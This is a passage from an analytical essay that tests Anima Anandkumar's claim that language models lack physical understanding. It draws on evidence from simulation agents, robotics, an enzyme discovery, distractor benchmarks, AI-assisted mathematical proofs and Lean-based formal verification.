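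None of these networks was a language model. In a small extra experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt never said that the values were forces, and all three models date from the first half of 2025. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise it in the numbers. A short program could have found it by checking whether the values fell with the square of the distance.

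### Writing and running a simulation

Anandkumar doubts that a wing designed by ChatGPT would fly. Her doubt is reasonable when the model answers straight away, but an agent, meaning a language model that can use software over many steps, can write a simulation, run it and correct its mistakes.

Researchers have tested this mostly with OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating fluids. To use it, an engineer writes files that describe the shape, the fluid and the mesh, which is the grid of cells on which the program solves the equations. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) reports how older language models did when they had to write all the files at once and could not run them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 4.5% of basic cases and 0.7% of advanced ones. Four of the six models never succeeded. The files looked plausible, scoring 67% to 91% for structure on the basic cases, but hardly any ran.

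Agents do much better. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) describes FlamePilot, an agent that had a folder of OpenFOAM tutorials and could correct its own errors. It succeeded in 44% of 16 advanced cases written by experts, up from a previous best of 25%. The score may understate its ability a little, since its meshes for some complicated shapes were better than those in the benchmark's own solutions.

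*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could handle two-dimensional flow around a single obstacle, and that OpenFOAM's detailed error messages helped them fix their mistakes. They had more trouble with mistakes that produced no error message, such as a mesh that left out the obstacle. MiniMax-M2.1 often failed to build an adequate mesh even when the simulation ran, while GPT-5.2 more often got the shape right.

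In November 2026, Yin, Chen and colleagues reported in *EasyFoam* that simulations which run successfully still often fail to meet the numerical standards or target values set for them. They argue that earlier tests missed this because they used tutorial-level cases and mainly checked whether the program finished. Their agent diagnoses errors using evidence from each simulation and turns its experience into reusable skills. Its results met the criteria substantially more often than other agents' results did.

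These results give Anandkumar's argument some support. A program can report a missing file, but it usually won't report that the user has simulated the wrong thing. Spotting that takes some physical sense, and agents have less of it than their fluency with the software suggests. But an engineer's judgement is enough for this, and that requires far less than the ability to compute turbulent flow internally. The gap between GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 also suggests that better language models have more of this judgement.

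### Games and robots

Anandkumar helped produce some of the best early evidence that a language model can direct action in a world it has never experienced. In 2023 she co-authored *Voyager*, in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. The system gave GPT-4 a text description of what had happened, and GPT-4 revised each program until it worked and could be saved in a library for later use. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents.

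*Eureka*, another 2023 paper she co-authored, dealt more directly with physics. GPT-4 wrote reward functions, formulas that score a robot's performance, and a separate network learned to control the robot by trial and error in a physics simulator. GPT-4 then used the results to improve the formula. Its formulas outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and the method trained a simulated hand to spin a pen.

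In both cases the language model chose what to try, and the game or simulator supplied the physics. This is good evidence that a language model can be useful in physical tasks without a simulator of its own. It is weaker evidence of competence in the real world, since Minecraft has simplified physics and the hand was simulated. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that most discerning researchers would accept an AI system as AGI only after it had operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time, which neither project attempted.

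### An enzyme found by reading DNA

One test of the haystack argument comes from biology and uses data that are a kind of text. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked agents running Anthropic's Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They reported the results in September 2026 in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

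*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One agent made the discovery while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, where it noticed a repeating pattern. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but lacked the genes that normally accompany it.

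This search left people with far fewer ideas to check. Its nineteen reports were few enough to read, and at least one contained something worth testing in the laboratory. That would have been very unlikely if language models' ideas were no better than random guesses.

But the search could not establish what the system does. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last updated on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown. Anandkumar is right that experiments are the bottleneck here. Her remedy wouldn't obviously remove it, though, because nobody has equations that would predict what an unfamiliar enzyme does inside a living cell.

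Credit for the finding is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. If Claude did draw on that research, the case is weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries on their own. The pattern itself would be no less real, and an error is less likely because a second team also found it.

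### Inside the model or within its reach

Both sides can agree that an idea about the physical world needs a physical check, but they disagree about whether that check must be built into the system that produces the idea.

Anandkumar's best reason for combining language models with neural operators is what she described to Business Standard as "directional feedback", since a simple pass or fail doesn't show a designer how to improve the design. But engineers have long obtained similar guidance from conventional solvers by using adjoint methods. A language model could also call a neural operator as it calls any other program.

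Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, takes a position between the two. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Anandkumar's, Tenenbaum (2026) agrees that intelligence requires more than language, since young children and animals learn about the world without it. But he would keep the language model to translate a situation into a program that models the world. That program would be a separate part of the same system, and would work out what is likely to be true or what to do. The language model could then be much smaller than today's, because it would only have to understand language.

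Tan and Jaiswal see a problem with leaving physical skills to separate tools. If one excludes movement from AGI as mere robotics, one could exclude vision and language for the same reason, until only abstract reasoning is left. They add that even abstract plans depend on physical facts. A route is not feasible if the ceiling is too low or the floor cannot bear the load, and a tool that could check these things does not help a planner that fails to call it. The fluid-simulation agents that left out the obstacle made this kind of mistake.

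Access to a simulator is therefore not enough, because the model also has to choose the right problem, set it up properly and notice when the answer makes no sense. Current agents do this unreliably, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they need an internal simulation of the physics to do it better. Simulators also have limits. Anandkumar notes that solving the exact quantum equations for a molecule with about 100 electrons would take longer than the age of the universe with current methods, and a language model that calls a conventional solver faces the same limit. A neural operator might provide a usable approximation, which would make it a better tool for the language model. This would show that language models alone are insufficient only if "alone" means without tools.

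## Test scores, mathematical reasoning and proof checking

Much of the case that language models are close to AGI rests on test scores, which Anandkumar distrusts when the training data resemble the test. In early 2025 she told Nasscom that doing well on such tests is closer to supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) than to AGI. Her example was mathematics, where developers train models on large numbers of artificial problems and Olympiad problems follow a structure. She contrasted this with how human mathematicians build up foundations and then look for new connections. She also said that researchers had confused models by adding something irrelevant, such as a rhyme, to a maths problem.

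Her own group had already found good evidence for the first point. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023), a paper she co-authored, studied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People who write Lean proofs often put similar theorems next to each other, and some of these have identical proofs. If one is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a model can prove the second from memory. Yang and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had overestimated their models, and they built a harder test in which the proofs rely on theorems or definitions that no training proof had used.

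### Irrelevant information

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) is the study closest to her remark about rhymes. It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. Fifty versions of each template gave 5,000 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. Most of the 25 models tested did better on the originals, as one would expect if those questions had leaked into the training data. But GPT-4o scored about 95% on both, and the paper acknowledges that under a different statistical test the differences are not significant.

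The team then added statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Even eight worked examples of the same question without the extra statement did not help some models.

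Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The errors fit that explanation, since school problems seldom include a number the solver doesn't need. But children may well pick up the same habit from these problems.

A rhyme is a different kind of distraction because it is unrelated to the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a rhyme by adding a random document to each problem, including those from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students.

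| Test | Model | Score without distraction | Score with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems with an irrelevant statement (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| | o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| AIME 2025 with a random document (Lee and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% |

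The two tests are not directly comparable, but in both the smallest model lost the most. In *Seirênes* (May 2026), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues went further and trained a model both to write hints that would mislead itself and to solve problems despite them. A small model's hints lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by only 4 to 5 points. The training also raised the trained models' average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7 to 10 points. Anandkumar called failures of this kind "fundamental flaws", but they are probably not fundamental, since training reduces them.

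The weakness is worse when models use tools. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 74.8% to 40.0% when an unrelated chat came first. Lee and colleagues also found that giving a model tools improved its results on clean problems but worsened them on noisy ones, partly because the agent relied on whatever the tools returned. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a language model a simulator to make up for its lack of physics.

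The newest results on GSM-Symbolic are hard to interpret. In August, Ni (2026) reported in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main version, Claude Opus 4.6 75.7% and Gemini 3 only 26.4% with minimal thinking. The much weaker Llama 3 8B had scored about 75% in 2024, and Claude did better on a harder version with an extra step, so the set-up may explain some of the low scores. Ni did not repeat the test with irrelevant statements.

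Ni's results on plain arithmetic fit Anandkumar's objection better. GPT-5.4 got 76.6% of answers exactly right when the numbers were in the standard range, but 40.2% when they were longer. Gemini 3 with extended thinking fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, though it used about 21 times as many tokens as with minimal thinking.

### New mathematics and new games

Models have become much better at mathematics. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). Anandkumar's objection still applies, because the problems are new each year but follow the structure she described.

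Solving open research problems is harder to attribute to memorization than scoring well on tests. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had proved it before, so no training set contained a proof. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle.

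On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement on Alpöge's website that he found the proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

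These proofs refute the claim that success in mathematics comes only from practice on similar problems. They also weaken Anandkumar's contrast between language models and human mathematicians, since finding a way to combine two ideas is the sort of connection she had in mind. The local smoothing proof is better evidence of what a language model can do alone than the Riemann proof, because an expert chose the direction for the Riemann proof.

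ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a player can work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. That November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

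This rapid rise is impressive, but Anandkumar's objection is stronger here than it is for the proofs. Developers had eight months to practise on games of this type, and a 30-point difference between set-ups suggests that part of the score depends on the software around the model. Still, working out unfamiliar rules by trial and error is close to her 2021 definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to different environments.

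None of these results measures physical understanding. The games follow invented rules. Local smoothing comes closest because it concerns a wave equation, but someone can prove a theorem about all waves without being able to predict how a particular bridge will shake in the wind. The results therefore don't affect her physical requirement for AGI, but she can no longer argue that high scores in mathematics merely reflect familiar problems.

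### Why long proofs need checking

Anandkumar has a more constructive response to unreliable reasoning, which is to have a computer check it. In *Daedalus*, Anandkumar writes that without verifiers, errors "can build up catastrophically over long reasoning chains". Suppose each step is right with probability p and errors are independent. The chance that all n steps are right is

pⁿ

If each step has a probability p = 0.99 of being correct, a 100-step proof is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries that step again, it can finish the 1,000-step proof in about 1,010 single-step attempts. The calculation understates the accuracy of models that reread and correct their work, but it shows why longer proofs are harder to get right.

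Models still struggled with long proofs in the spring of 2026. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models proofs with parts hidden and found that their main difficulty had become staying consistent across hundreds of steps. On the 50 hardest problems, GPT-5.4 got half as many completely right as the older GPT-5.2, though the sample is small. The paper also concludes from the models' reasoning that they were not simply matching patterns.

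Lean removes the uncertainty about individual steps. A very short theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the claim that two natural numbers give the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. If someone changed the claim to `a + b = b + a + 1`, Lean would reject the proof.

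Finding the right theorem to cite is often the hard part. To prove that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, for example, it helps to know that n divided by n leaves no remainder, a theorem in a different file. A language model that relies on memorised theorem names fails when a proof needs a theorem it has not encountered in use. LeanDojo's prover, ReProver, therefore searches the library. It first rules out everything that the current file cannot use, which cuts the candidates from about 128,000 to 33,000 on average. A trained retriever then picks a few that look relevant, and a transformer reads them with the current goal and writes the next step. Lean either reports an error or returns what remains to be proved, and the search for a proof continues.

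ReProver proved 51.2% of theorems in the main evaluation, compared with 29.0% for GPT-4, which had no training for the task. Without retrieval, ReProver proved 47.6%, so retrieval helped only modestly. LeanDojo's larger contribution was to make the tools, data and model public, when earlier provers built on language models had all been private.

Progress since then has been rapid. In March 2026 the best model in *FormalProofBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid Lean proofs for 33.5% of graduate-level problems. In November, Hsiang, George and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *LeanDojo-v2*, the latest version of the toolkit from Anandkumar's group, that even the strongest models struggle with harder Lean theorems, but this was out of date by the end of the month. Their remedy, further training on proofs from one branch of mathematics, may still help users of smaller open models.

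### Whether the checker has to come first

Anandkumar goes further in *Daedalus* and calls step-by-step checking "essential for AI to prove long theorems". If she means that AI needs such checking to find proofs, the local smoothing proof is a counterexample. OpenAI's models found it on 18 October, a day before the Lean version, so the argument was complete before Lean had checked it.

Checking may still have mattered during training. Zhang and colleagues say recent progress in reasoning has come mainly from training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers. But the program usually checks only the final answer, which is a much weaker test than confirming each step.

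If she means trusting proofs, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis strongly supports her. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Even one error per million lines would leave about 17 errors. There is no readable alternative either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code, and two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed the proof within a day.

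Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. If someone defines "prime" wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. As Yates points out, experts still have to compare the formal statement with the conjecture. They only have to compare a few definitions, which is far easier than reading 17 million lines.

### Proving what a neural network will do

Anandkumar's group now applies the same idea to neural networks. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that engineers often verify one version of a network and run another. Converting a network for a verification program can change small details, such as how it rounds numbers or pads an image, so the guarantee may not apply to the network in use. TorchLean lets people define a network once in Lean, then train and verify it there.

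A typical guarantee is a bound on the output. Take one unit of a network that computes

max(0, 2x − y + 1)

where x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1. The term 2x lies between 0 and 2, and −y between −1 and 0, so the output must lie between 0 and 3. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits for the whole network that hold for every permitted input, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. The limits tend to become too wide in deep networks, because the method ignores how the values depend on one another. TorchLean therefore also supports tighter methods, and it can check bounds that an outside program has calculated.

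Latent Space suggests controlling a fusion reactor as a use. An engineer might prove that a network will never request more than a certain current for any sensor readings in the normal range. The proof would not cover all the code running in the reactor, because George and colleagues leave out the fast code for graphics chips. It would also not show that the plasma stays stable below that current, because that depends on the plasma itself.

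### What a proof says about the physical world

Lean can verify a proof that an object falling from rest with constant acceleration g travels ½gt² in time t. The formula is roughly right for a stone dropped from a tower but wrong for a feather, and the proof is valid either way. Lean can also verify theorems about a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance.

The same distinction applies to research on fluids. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, always have smooth solutions. Anandkumar wrote in *Daedalus* that neural networks had helped make progress on it while people did the symbolic reasoning, and she asked whether AI could do both. Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in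 November. But either answer is about the equations, and only measurements can show how well they describe real water, which consists of molecules.

Anandkumar mostly separates the question of whether the mathematics is correct from the question of whether it describes nature. She calls formal reasoning "complementary" to physical modelling and hopes it will guarantee that equations and their approximations are correct. A proof can show that an approximation stays close to an equation, but it cannot guarantee that the equation matches nature. She is less careful when she writes that we learn "what works in the real world" from knowledge of physics, since a design can satisfy every equation in a model and still fail because of something the model left out.

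She describes the catheter more cautiously. She told Nasscom that such designs need physical testing and that her team was surprised when theirs worked in the laboratory on the first try.
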